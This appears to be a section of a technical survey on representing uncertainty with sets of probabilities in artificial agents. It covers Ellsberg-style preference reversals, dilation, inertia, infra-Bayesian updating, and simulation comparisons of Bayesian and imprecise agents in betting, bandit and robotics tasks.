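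Other philosophers reject Elga's premise. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that it rests on assumptions about rationality that are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from two bets. DiGiovanni, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, denies more generally that how well an agent performs in decisions can settle what it ought to believe. A designer still has to stop the agent from giving up $5, even if DiGiovanni is right about belief, and can do so by having the agent choose whole plans.

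### A preference that reverses

Elga's agent learns nothing between its choices. Receiving information between choices creates a different problem, which affects maximin as well. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A maximin agent prefers a £100 bet on "black or yellow", whose lower expectation is £66.67, to a £100 bet on "red or yellow", whose lower expectation is £33.33. Suppose someone now draws a ball and tells the agent only that it is not yellow.

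The agent updates every distribution in its set. If black had probability b before, it now has probability b / (1/3 + b), which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so red can have any probability from 1/3 to 1. The bet on "black or yellow" can now win only on black, so its lower expectation is £0, while the bet on "red or yellow" has a lower expectation of £33.33. The agent would like to swap the first bet for the second. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have paid £100 and the agent would have been willing to swap. So before the draw, the agent prefers a bet that it knows it will be willing to give up whatever it learns about the ball.

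Preferences can reverse even without a wide range of probabilities. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) includes a version of the urn in which the probability of black is between 1/4 and 5/12. When bets are ranked by their lowest probability of winning, "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by 0.667 to 0.583, but red beats black by 0.444 to 0.429 after the news that the ball is not yellow.

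This reversal can make the agent prefer not to receive information. If it is told nothing, it keeps a bet with a lower expectation of £66.67. If it is going to be told whether the ball is yellow, it expects to end up with the bet on "red or yellow", whose lower expectation before it is told is £33.33. It would therefore pay up to £33.33 not to be told. Under expected utility, free information that the agent can ignore never has a negative value.

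Hanany and Klibanoff give a simple argument that no updating method can solve this for an agent that considers only what can still happen. Ellsberg's pattern also includes a preference for betting on red over black when yellow pays nothing. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, both of Ellsberg's choices become a choice between red and black. The agent must pick the same colour in both cases, so it has to abandon one of its earlier preferences. For example, it could update only the distributions that gave the news the highest probability. The only one left is then the distribution with no yellow balls, under which black is twice as likely as red. The agent keeps its preference for "black or yellow" but abandons its preference for red over black.

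This argument doesn't depend on sets of distributions, so it also applies to the earlier agent that made Ellsberg's choices with one distribution and CVaR. If that agent learns that the ball is not yellow and updates by Bayes' rule, its scores become about 0.35 for red and 0.23 for black, so it too gives up "black or yellow". An agent that maximises expected utility avoids the reversal only because it never had Ellsberg's preferences.

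### Remembering what yellow would have paid

The infra-Bayesian update, in the form that Aryal and colleagues use, keeps both preferences because its offsets carry forward the return expected from excluded outcomes. In the choice between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", a yellow ball would have paid £100, so the offset is £100 times the original probability of yellow. For three members of the set, the result is:

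| Original probability of black | Scale (probability of "not yellow") | Offset | Value of red | Value of black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | £66.67 | £100 | £66.67 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | £33.33 | £66.67 | £66.67 |
| 2/3 | 1 | £0 | £33.33 | £66.67 |

The lower expectation is £33.33 for red and £66.67 for black, the same as before the draw, so the agent stays with "black or yellow". Rescaling changes nothing in this case. In the other choice, yellow would have paid nothing, so every offset is zero. Before rescaling, red is worth £33.33 under every member of the set and black is worth £0 under the worst one, so the agent stays with red.

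In general, the agent ranks its remaining options after an update as it would have ranked them in advance, because an option's updated value, before rescaling, equals the whole plan's value at the start. Rescaling does not change the order.

Elga's question about Sally applies here too, because the agent's choice now depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. If the agent cares only about money, why should payments it can no longer receive affect its choice? The available answer is that a policy that takes them into account has a higher guaranteed return when evaluated at the start. That may be sufficient for a designer who chooses the policy then, but it may not be for someone who acquires the agent after the draw.

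Hanany and Klibanoff preserve the first choice by discarding some distributions from the set, depending on the bets on offer. In their version of the urn, the updated probability of the colour with the known share must be between 1/2 and 4/7 if yellow pays nothing, and between 4/9 and 1/2 if yellow pays. Adding a third option that pays 19/36 on either remaining colour changes the ranges to [19/36, 4/7] and [4/9, 17/36], which do not overlap, so the agent needs different beliefs about the same ball in the two problems. Hanany and Klibanoff also prove that no update to an ordinary set of distributions can always preserve the agent's ranking of all the available options that pay the same if yellow is drawn, rather than just the best one. The infra-Bayesian rule can preserve this ranking because its scales and offsets hold information that an ordinary set lacks.

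### Rectangular sets and their price

Economists have also tried changing the set of probability distributions instead of the update rule. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) considers agents that use maximin at every point and ignore outcomes that are no longer possible. Epstein and Schneider prove that such an agent's preferences are consistent over time if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each member by Bayes' rule. Rectangular here means that the set contains every combination of a probability for the next piece of news with the possible beliefs after it. Planners also use rectangularity to make robust MDPs easier to solve.

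The urn's set of probabilities is not rectangular when the agent learns whether the ball is yellow. There are always 60 black and yellow balls in total, so a lower probability of yellow means a higher share of black among the non-yellow balls. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to let the probability of yellow and the probability of black given "not yellow" vary separately, each from 0 to 2/3.

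Under one new member of the set, the ball is certainly red. The lower expectation of "black or yellow" therefore falls from £66.67 to £0, while that of "red or yellow" stays at £33.33. The agent now prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the news, so it is consistent, but Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that this comes "at the cost of reversing the ranking" that Ellsberg's example was meant to explain. The agent also acts as if the probability of red could be anywhere from 1/9 to 1, although it knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red.

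Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is 1/3 under every member and black can have any share of the rest. A designer who wants consistency therefore has to know in advance what the agent will observe and when. This requirement is much harder to meet for an agent that chooses its own experiments than for a robot with a fixed set of sensors.

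Epstein and Schneider reply that a rectangular set can be larger than the set of probabilities the agent thinks possible, and is built from that set so that the agent can reason backwards from the end. They also think that many models need no such enlargement. For example, if a price moves up or down by 1 each day, and a trader knows only that the probability of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6 and may differ from day to day, the natural set is already rectangular. The urn is different because the number of black balls is fixed but unknown, and it affects both the news and what follows. The unknown steady wind in the drone example does the same.

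A similar restriction applies when an agent averages over the set of distributions instead of judging each option by the worst one. The smooth ambiguity model does this by putting a prior over the distributions and penalising options whose expected value varies between them. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the model needs a condition similar to rectangularity if the agent is to stay consistent while considering only outcomes that are still possible.

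### Dilation

New information can also widen a range of probabilities, an effect statisticians call dilation. The philosopher Roger White gave an example. An agent has no idea whether a claim is true, but a friend knows. The friend paints over a fair coin to hide which side is heads, then writes "claim" on one side and "not claim" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "claim" facing up.

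Before the toss, every member of the agent's set gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the coin lands with "claim" facing up, it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true. A member that gives the claim probability x gives this observation a probability of x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, and gives heads a probability of (x/2) / (1/2) = x given the observation. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads. If "not claim" faces up instead, the probability of heads is 1 − x, which has the same range. The agent therefore knows that seeing either side of the coin will replace a precise probability with complete ignorance.

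White objects that this violates the reflection principle, under which an agent that knows what its opinion will be tomorrow should already hold that opinion today. The observation also seems irrelevant, since an agent that knows nothing about the claim should learn nothing about the coin from that observation.

The Encyclopedia answers the second point by looking at the members one at a time. After the observation, a member that gave the claim probability 1 gives heads probability 1, and a member that gave the claim probability 0 gives heads probability 0. The observation is irrelevant only for a member with x equal to 1/2. The members all gave heads the same probability at first because the coin was fair, but they differ on what the writing indicates, and the wider range correctly reflects that heads now depends on something the agent knows nothing about. An agent with a single probability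 avoids dilation here, but it can treat the writing as irrelevant only by giving the unknown claim a probability of exactly 1/2, and critics say it has no grounds for doing so.

The reply to the reflection argument is similar. A member that moves to x after one observation would have moved to 1 − x after the other, and these average to its original 1/2, so each member satisfies the reflection principle. The two updated sets differ even though they give heads the same range, and the reflection argument fails because it relies only on the ranges.

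These replies support dilation as a description of what the agent knows, but dilation still causes a problem for the agent's choices. Suppose a ticket that pays £1 on heads costs 40p. Before looking at the coin, a maximin agent expects to gain 10p by buying the ticket. Once the agent looks, the ticket's lower expectation is zero, so the agent refuses it. The agent would therefore pay up to 10p not to look. Planning ahead solves this problem, as it solved Elga's, because a policy of buying the ticket whichever side faces up gains 10p on average under every probability function in the agent's set.

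### Inertia

A set can also fail to narrow. Lassiter's set of all Beta priors leaves the chance of heads almost anywhere between 0 and 1 after 300 tosses, and Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, shows that the problem does not depend on coins or Beta priors. An urn contains either only green marbles or exactly one tenth green marbles, and the agent's probability for "all green" ranges from 0 to 1. The agent draws marbles, putting each one back. After n green marbles in a row, a member that started at p has moved to

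p / [p + (1 − p) / 10ⁿ]

A member that started at one in a million reaches about 0.5 after six green marbles and 0.91 after seven. But however many green marbles appear, some other member started low enough to remain near zero, so the range is still 0 to 1. Leaving out 0 and 1 themselves does not help, since there is no lowest probability above zero.

Excluding extreme priors helps, and excluding only the most extreme ones can be enough. If the agent's range starts at 0.01 to 0.99, four green marbles raise the lower end to 0.990. If it starts at 0.00001 to 0.99999, seven green marbles do the same. Lowering the starting point a thousandfold requires only three more draws because each green marble is ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. If each draw were weaker evidence, the choice of endpoints would matter for more draws.

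The agent then no longer starts in total ignorance, but Rinard argues it never should have. Someone who knows nothing about the marbles in one urn should be less confident of drawing green from it than from an urn with 999,999 green marbles and one white. Every member of a reasonable set must therefore give green a probability below 0.999999 in the unknown urn. This rules out the range from 0 to 1, with or without its endpoints, but does not settle where the range should end. Rinard thinks any exact endpoint would be falsely precise, and suggests reading a range only as ruling out the probabilities outside it.

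Another solution keeps the total ignorance but changes the update. The agent could drop every member that gave the data less than a tenth of the probability that the best member gave them. After four green marbles, this removes the members that started below about 0.1, and the range for "all green" becomes 0.999 to 1. So an agent can begin with the full range and still learn by dropping members that predicted badly. But this update does not prevent reversals. In Ellsberg's urn, even the distribution with no black balls gives "not yellow" a third of the highest probability in the set, so the agent would drop nothing and would switch bets as before.

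### Which objections apply to sets themselves

Permissive rules wrongly allow an agent to refuse both of Elga's bets when it applies them to one choice at a time. The urn reversal occurs when an agent uses maximin, updates every distribution in its set, and considers only what can still happen. It does not affect an agent that prefers one option to another only when the first is better under every distribution. If changing its plan after some piece of news would be better under every updated distribution, the changed plan was already better under every distribution beforehand. Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, similarly finds that in a model of markets, updating every distribution by Bayes' rule guarantees consistency for traders with incomplete preferences of this kind. Such traders may, however, be unable to rank red and black.

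| Agent | Elga's bets | Ellsberg's two preferences | Considers payoffs that can no longer occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One distribution, expected utility | takes at least one | never has both | no |
| Maximin with foresight, updating each member | takes at least one | has both, then reverses one | no |
| Maximin with foresight, rectangular set | takes at least one | loses one in advance | no |
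| Maximality, one choice at a time | may refuse both | has neither | no |
| Maximin with the infra-Bayesian update | takes at least one | keeps both | yes |

Inertia affects only sets of priors that include members arbitrarily close to certainty, and only if the agent never drops a member for predicting badly. Evidence cannot move a single prior of exactly 0 or 1 either. Dilation is the objection that most clearly applies to sets themselves, since it follows from updating the members and does not depend on how the agent chooses. The wider range of probabilities is defensible as a report of what the agent knows, and the harm comes from a decision rule that uses the new range without taking the earlier plan into account.

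Defenders of a single distribution can still point out that expected utility gives consistent plans whatever order information arrives in, without keeping track of payoffs that can no longer occur. An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices has to either accept inconsistent plans for some orders of information or keep track of those payoffs, whether it uses a set of distributions or one distribution and a measure of caution.

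## Which representation leads to better decisions

An agent can follow a consistent plan and still earn little reward. Several teams have therefore programmed agents that represent uncertainty in different ways, given them the same task and compared their rewards.

### A thousand bets on an unknown coin

In the coin-betting simulations by Radzvilas and colleagues, one test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, whose chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The players know only that this chance is fixed. In each game they watch four tosses, then either abstain or bet on the fifth at a random price δ between 0 and 1. A bet on heads costs δ and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. A bet on tails costs 1 − δ and pays 1 if it lands tails. Players see every toss, even when they abstain, and remember it for the rest of the test.

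A player whose probability of heads is q expects to gain q − δ by betting on heads and δ − q by betting on tails. The Bayesian player starts with the flat prior Beta(1,1), and therefore bets on heads if its probability of heads is above the price δ and on tails if it is below. The imprecise players start with a set of priors and use one of nine decision rules. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, a follow-up by Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), uses a set that runs from Beta(1,99) to Beta(99,1), so the probability that the first toss lands heads is between 0.01 and 0.99.

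The follow-up gives an example with 24 heads in 25 tosses and a price of 0.55. The Bayesian player's probability of heads is 25/27, or 0.93, so it bets on heads. The imprecise players' probabilities still range from 0.2 to 0.984, and what they do depends on the rule:

| Decision rule | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Maximin | abstain |
| Minimax regret | abstain |
| "Pessimist": 3/4 of the weight on the lower expectation | abstain |
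| "Optimist": 3/4 of the weight on the upper expectation | heads |
| Interval dominance, with a random choice among what is left | heads, tails or abstain |
| Act on the probability in the range closest to 1/2 | tails |

In the original tests, none of the nine rules beat the Bayesian player with any coin. Some matched it when the coin was less biased, but the Bayesian player consistently earned more when the bias was strong. It also ended with a net loss less often than any imprecise player, because a player that abstains in the early games has no winnings to absorb its later losses. This is surprising, since people often defend sets of probabilities as the cautious choice. In the follow-up, interval dominance was by far the worst rule for avoiding net losses, because a player that chooses at random will sometimes bet on tails when the coin nearly always lands heads.

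*The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2024) examines how far a designer should put the ability to represent ignorance ahead of performance. A wide set of probabilities represents the players' lack of information better, but it needs more data before it is narrow enough to guide a bet.

### How much the starting priors weigh

The source of the gap can be calculated from the rules of the game. If every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a player who knows the coin's chance of heads, p, earns (p² + (1 − p)²) / 2 per game on average, which is 0.41 for p = 0.9. A player who acts on an estimate q earns (q − p)² less on average, because it bets on the wrong side when the price falls between q and p. A maximin player with probabilities from l to u abstains when the price is in that range, so its average shortfall is the mean of (p − l)² and (u − p)².

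The optimist, the best imprecise player in the follow-up, never abstains. It bets on heads whenever the price is below the midpoint of its range, which is (50 + k) / (100 + n) after k heads in n tosses. A Bayesian with the single prior Beta(50,50) would make exactly the same bets. The contest between the optimist and the flat-prior player therefore compares two priors, one flat and one that gives high probability to the coin being close to fair.

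The set that runs from Beta(1,99) to Beta(99,1) is almost an imprecise Beta model with s = 100, while Bernard suggests an s of 1 or 2. With s = 2, the range starts slightly wider than in the simulations, but after 25 tosses it is only 0.07 wide, compared with 0.78 for s = 100. The midpoint is then always the same as the flat-prior player's probability, so an optimist with s = 2 would match that player bet for bet. For a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, the formulas give these average profits:

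| Player | First game | Average over 1,000 games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the coin's chance of heads | 0.41 | 0.410 |
| Single prior Beta(1,1) | 0.38 | 0.410 |
| Maximin, s = 2 | 0.35 | 0.410 |
| Optimist, s = 100 | 0.26 | 0.407 |
| Maximin, s = 100 | 0.04 | 0.402 |
| Single prior Beta(1,99) | −0.32 | 0.395 |

The imprecise players' disadvantage comes mostly from priors that take about 100 tosses to outweigh, and much less from using a range of probabilities. Even with those priors, maximin loses only about 2% of the possible profit over a whole test. A set with s = 2 leaves out Beta(50,50), so Lassiter's objection that a small set assumes some knowledge still applies, and part of the dilemma remains.

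The last row of the table shows that a badly chosen single prior can do worse than any of these sets. *A Battle in the Statistics Wars* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2021) found the same in an earlier version of the game. With a coin that landed heads 10% of the time, a Bayesian with the flat prior earned an average of 0.406 per game over the first ten games, while one with the prior Beta(100,1), which expects almost nothing but heads, earned 0.024. After 1,000 games, the averages were 0.410 and 0.402. According to the 2024 follow-up, indefinitely many Bayesian players would lose to the imprecise ones, so the simulations support the flat prior for this game, but not single priors in general.

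The follow-up wrongly suggests that the Bayesian player with a flat prior would do badly if it could also bet on the total number of heads in all 5,000 tosses, because it would confidently expect about 2,500. A flat prior makes every total equally likely. The player would confidently expect about 2,500 if it had a Beta(50,50) prior, which is the prior behind the bets that the optimist copies.

### Three other ways to update

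The main purpose of the follow-up was to find out whether Dempster's rule would remove the gap. Radzvilas and colleagues gave the Dempster–Shafer players a starting mass of 0.01 on heads, 0.01 on tails and 0.98 on the set of both, which matches the imprecise players' starting range. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the Dempster–Shafer range is 0.206 to 0.976, barely narrower than 0.2 to 0.984. The team ran 1,000 tests for each coin. With a 0.1 chance of heads, the players made these average numbers of choices per test:

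| Player | Heads | Tails | Abstain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single flat prior | 102.5 | 897.5 | 0 |
| Optimist, set of priors | 132.6 | 867.4 | 0 |
| Optimist, Dempster–Shafer | 132.9 | 867.1 | 0 |
| Maximin, set of priors | 94.2 | 829.0 | 76.8 |
| Maximin, Dempster–Shafer | 94.9 | 829.3 | 75.8 |

Dempster's rule made no detectable difference to profits or to the frequency of net losses, even in the first five games, but the design almost guaranteed this result. The tosses gave heads a mass of (1 + k) / (100 + n), which is the lower end of the imprecise player's range. Combining it with a starting belief that leaves 98% of the mass uncommitted hardly changes it. A belief-function agent that turned the tosses into masses differently might learn much faster.

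*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) tests Alpha Cut, a rule that drops the members of the set that predicted the evidence badly. In this study, it kept members that gave the evidence at least 75% of the highest probability any member gave it. The optimist did no better with this rule. In one example, a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads has landed heads eight times in nine, and the price is 0.7. The flat-prior player's probability of heads is 0.82, so it correctly bets on heads. The optimist's range is 0.08 to 0.98, with a midpoint of 0.53, so it bets on tails. The Alpha Cut player also bets on tails.

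That example compares the probabilities that members give to a single toss, once for heads and once for tails, instead of applying the cut to the nine tosses. It gets ranges of 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.69 to 0.92 for tails, which are inconsistent because the lower ends add up to more than 1. If the player instead dropped the members that gave all nine tosses too little probability, the range for heads would be about 0.79 to 0.94, and every rule would bet on heads. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against dropping members that predict badly, which is one of the remedies for inertia.

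Calibration, an approach that comes from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, did match the Bayesian player. It takes its range from a confidence interval, roughly the chances of heads that would not make the observed tosses too surprising. At a 50% confidence level, a single head gives a range of 0.25 to 1. A calibrated optimist begins with the full range from 0 to 1 and earns about as much as the flat-prior player. Earnings depend on the confidence level. In the 2021 simulations, a player using interval dominance earned 0.404 per game with 50% intervals and 0.372 with 99% intervals over the first ten games with the 0.1 coin. Calibrated agents are not consistent over time, so a bookmaker can arrange a series of bets on which they are certain to lose.

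### A trap behind the better arm

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a problem where a wrong choice can lose 1,000, compared with at most 1 for a wrong bet on a coin. The agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent is not told which is which. The world may be safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm with the 0.7 probability also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000.

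All the agents begin with equal probabilities for which arm is better. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has none, and judges each choice by whichever kind of world is worse for it, using the update that keeps track of excluded outcomes. The table shows the results for agents that always pick the arm they currently value most:

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
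| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. The arm then yields 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull on average, 9.6 less than the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 means the agent typically pulled the trapped arm once, and 609.6 means about 63 times. In a safe world, choosing the worse arm adds only 0.4 to regret per round, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose it 99 times out of 100.

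Aryal and colleagues also tested Bayesian agents that use posterior sampling. With the wrong prior, the agents' catastrophe rate was 0.645, almost the same as before. With the right prior it was 0.075, higher than for the agent that picked the best arm, because the sampling sometimes drew a safe world.

The Bayesian agent's wrong prior was very far off, and a much rougher guess would have protected it. If r is the probability that the world is risky, the arm that pays more often is worth 0.7 − 10r per pull, and the other is worth 0.3. The first is better only if r is below 4%. A Bayesian agent that gave safe and risky worlds equal probabilities would therefore avoid the trap, as the infra-Bayesian agent did, and would lose just as much in safe worlds. The experiment tested only Bayesian agents with priors of 1% and 99%.

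### Two arms with known ranges

In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, the agent knows that arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly adversarial process chooses both probabilities afresh in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2. At worst, its expected reward is 0.3 per round lower than if it had pulled the other arm, which happens when arm 1's probability is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4. For an agent that always pulls arm 1, the difference can be as much as 0.5.

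The infra-Bayesian agent had a lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents in this experiment, but each Bayesian agent was certain that the two probabilities were at one particular corner of the allowed region, and some corners favour arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the whole region would also choose arm 2, whose average probability is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for arm 1. They correctly point out that the ranges alone do not determine which prior a Bayesian should use, but a designer who used the uniform prior, the most obvious choice, would get the same behaviour.

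The infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 gives higher rewards for thousands of rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this because a hostile mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive, then lower its reward once the agent switched. But the agent could guard against that and still learn if it used Exp3, a bandit algorithm that does nearly as well over a long run as the best single arm. It would then average close to 0.4 per round or better, and it could benefit if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards.

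### Robots with altered bodies

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning often train an agent in one simulated environment and then test it in altered versions. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, and Reacher, a robot arm. The agent learned a policy and a predictive model in the normal environment. The team then left its neural networks alone and added a pessimistic planner, which works as follows at every step:

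1. The learned model predicts the next state.
2. The planner shifts the prediction, within a fixed radius, to the state that the agent values least.
3. It repeats this for up to 40 steps with Hopper and 5 with Reacher. It stops early if several copies of the model disagree too much about what comes next.
4. It picks the action that leads to the best results in these pessimistic forecasts.

Herremans and colleagues varied torso mass and friction in Hopper, and the arm's damping and gear ratio in Reacher. They trained five agents from different random starting points and ran each for 20 episodes per setting. Performance declined less with the pessimistic planner than without it under every kind of change, including when they changed two properties together.

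The team also ran the planner without the pessimistic shift. For Hopper, planning without it often gave no benefit, so the improvement came from the pessimism. For Reacher, ordinary planning made the agent considerably more robust. When the team removed the rule for stopping early in a Reacher test, the planner relied on predictions in regions where the model was poor, and the agent did worse than with no planner.

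The set also had to be the right size. In the tests that altered Hopper's torso, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well, but performance fell at 0.12. To choose the radius, the team raised it until the agent began to fail in the normal environment. They then made the planner stop progressively earlier when the models disagreed, until this added no more robustness. For a 20-step forecast with Hopper, the planner needs 0.09 to 0.15 seconds per step, depending on the graphics processor. That could be too slow for some robots.

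Herremans and colleagues compared their agent with one that had trained for a single body. A designer with a prior over masses and friction levels could instead train the agent on a random sample of bodies, a method known as domain randomisation. Herremans and colleagues mention that this method optimises average performance rather than the worst case, but they did not test it. Their results are therefore good evidence for planning with some allowance for error, but do not show whether a set or a prior is the better way to make that allowance.

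### Why the winner changes

The flat prior wins the coin game partly because a player that abstains still sees the toss, so it can learn without taking any risk. In the trap problem, the agent can learn about the trap only by pulling the dangerous arm, which rewards it as often as a good arm would until the first catastrophe. With a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, about 37% of agents that pulled the arm 100 times would never see one, and those agents would become more confident that their world was safe.

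Losses in the coin game are also easy to recover. The simulations assume that players always have enough money for the next bet, so nobody goes bankrupt after a bad start. But in the trap problem, an agent that loses 1,000 cannot win it back in 100 rounds that yield at most 1 each. If the trap took away only 10, the arm would still be worth 0.6 per pull, and an agent that avoided it would be making a mistake even in a risky world.

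The ranking in the trap problem also depends on how regret is scored. In mostly safe worlds, the Bayesian agent's median regret is 0.4, but the median doesn't reflect the rare risky worlds. Its average regret would be about 6.5, because it would lose about 600 in one world out of a hundred. That is still far below the infra-Bayesian agent's average of about 39. A designer who cared only about the worst kind of world would prefer the infra-Bayesian agent, since its typical regret in risky worlds is about 10, compared with about 600 for the Bayesian agent.

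To minimize average regret, a designer mainly needs to know whether the probability of a risky world is above or below 4%. Evidence that settles this is enough to choose a policy. Without it, the designer has to decide whether to give up 0.4 per round in a safe world to avoid losing 9.6 per round in a risky one.

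## Where the sets come from and how they can be checked

In most of these experiments, the experimenters gave the agents their sets of probabilities. Someone who builds a working agent has to find the set, keep it up to date and check whether it is any good.

### Intervals from data

Suppose an agent tries an action 100 times and reaches a certain state 60 times. The natural estimate of the transition probability is 0.6. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the true probability p. If p̂ is the observed frequency in n independent trials, then

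Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To get an interval that contains p with probability at least 1 − δ, the designer sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for the half-width ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and 100 trials give a half-width of 0.136, so the interval runs from 0.464 to 0.736. Increasing the number of trials a hundredfold, to 10,000, makes the interval only ten times narrower, with a half-width of 0.014.

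A robust plan relies on all its intervals at once, and if each of 1,000 intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true value, up to 50 may miss on average. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error probability among the intervals, so that each gets δ = 0.05 / 1,000. With 100 trials per transition, the half-width is then 0.23. The half-width depends on δ only through a logarithm, so 287 trials per transition are enough to bring it back to 0.136.

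In return, the designer gets a guarantee about the policy, which Schnitzer and colleagues prove for their factored models. If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, then the robust policy performs at least as well as its computed worst case with at least 95% probability.

The guaranteed return may be very low, however. Take the machine that yields 1 per period when it runs fast and is worth 40 when it runs slowly. Suppose the records show that it survived 99 of 100 fast periods. If the true survival probability q is 0.99, running fast is worth 50.3, but a robust planner uses the lower end of the interval:

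| Method (95% interval) | Lower end for q | Guaranteed value of running fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 0.854 | 6.5 |
| Exact binomial | 0.946 | 15.6 |
| Bayesian, prior Beta(1,1) | 0.946 | 15.8 |
| Bayesian, prior Beta(200,2) | 0.976 | 29.8 |

Under all four methods, the planner runs the machine slowly. If the machine kept surviving 99% of periods, a planner using Hoeffding's inequality would need about 70,000 periods of records before it ran the machine fast. With exact binomial intervals, which Schnitzer and colleagues use, it would need about 2,200. Badings and colleagues warn that Hoeffding's bound is usually very conservative. It is especially conservative here because it ignores that frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less.

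The Bayesian intervals contain the central 95% of the posterior. Badings and colleagues note that Bayesian methods can give tighter sets than the usual distance-based ones, and so less cautious policies. With a flat prior, the improvement over Hoeffding is almost the same as with the exact binomial method, which needs no prior. The Beta(200,2) prior, which might summarise records from similar machines, gives a larger improvement. The Hoeffding and binomial intervals contain the true q in at least 95% of possible datasets, whatever q is, whereas the Bayesian interval contains it with 95% probability if the prior is right. If the earlier machines were sturdier than this one, the Bayesian interval could miss the true q far more than 5% of the time.

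Data alone can also leave a robust planner with no usable guarantee. If a door opened on 10 of 100 attempts, Hoeffding's interval for the probability that it opens runs from 0 to 0.236. Because the interval includes zero, the planner cannot guarantee that the robot will ever get through. The designer has to specify that the door can open, which a single success proves.

### Are the bounds as arbitrary as a prior?

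The data give no reason to choose 95% confidence over another level. With 100 trials, the half-width of a Hoeffding interval is 0.163 at 99% confidence and 0.223 at 99.99%, and the choice between Hoeffding and exact intervals matters even more. A critic can therefore say that the designer has replaced an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary boundary, and DiGiovanni conceded the same point about ranges of belief.

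Bradley describes one reply, which is that the set is used to check whether a conclusion is robust to the choice of prior. The set's exact boundary matters only if the conclusion changes near it.

Another reply is that enlarging a set has a predictable effect. It can lower the guaranteed return but never raise it, and the larger set still contains the true model if the smaller one did. A designer who is unsure how large to make the set can therefore choose a larger one, knowing that the downside is lost reward. Changing a prior, by contrast, can move the estimate either way, as when two even spreads gave values of 31.0 and 49.3 for fast running. The designer can also choose a confidence level, which is a rate of error, by considering how bad a failure would be, without having an opinion about the machine.

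These replies work well for intervals computed from data. They work less well for an expert's estimate of "between 0.3 and 0.6", because both ends are judgements and nobody knows the error rate. Widening a range to be safe also has limits, which Bradley illustrates with flood defences. If climate models predict a moderate rise in sea level on average, a planner who looks only at the average may build walls that cannot cope with a large rise. Seeing the full range prevents this mistake. But Bradley adds that the full range of scenarios consistent with the models runs from an ice age to everyone dying of heatstroke, and no wall is a good response to all of them.

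A range of simulations can also be too narrow. Bradley describes a chaotic system and a model of it whose error is below one part in a thousand at each step. About eight steps ahead, all the simulated values can lie below 0.5 while all the values the real system could take lie above it. Any set built only from the simulated values will then exclude the truth, as would a single distribution fitted to them, even if the designer runs more simulations of the same model.

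### When the source of the data changes

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent trials from a fixed source, but conditions change as motors wear out and roads get wet. Suppose a robot's gripper succeeds in 90% of its first 1,000 attempts, then a part loosens and it succeeds in 70% of the next 200. The overall frequency is 0.867, and the 95% interval runs from 0.827 to 0.906. This narrow interval excludes the current success rate of 70%, and it will stay wrong for a long time because it still includes the old data.

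The simplest fix is a sliding window, which discards data older than some limit. With only the last 200 attempts, the interval runs from 0.604 to 0.796 and contains the new value. But the interval can never be narrower than 200 attempts allow, even if nothing changes for years, and the guarantee still depends on nothing having changed within the window.

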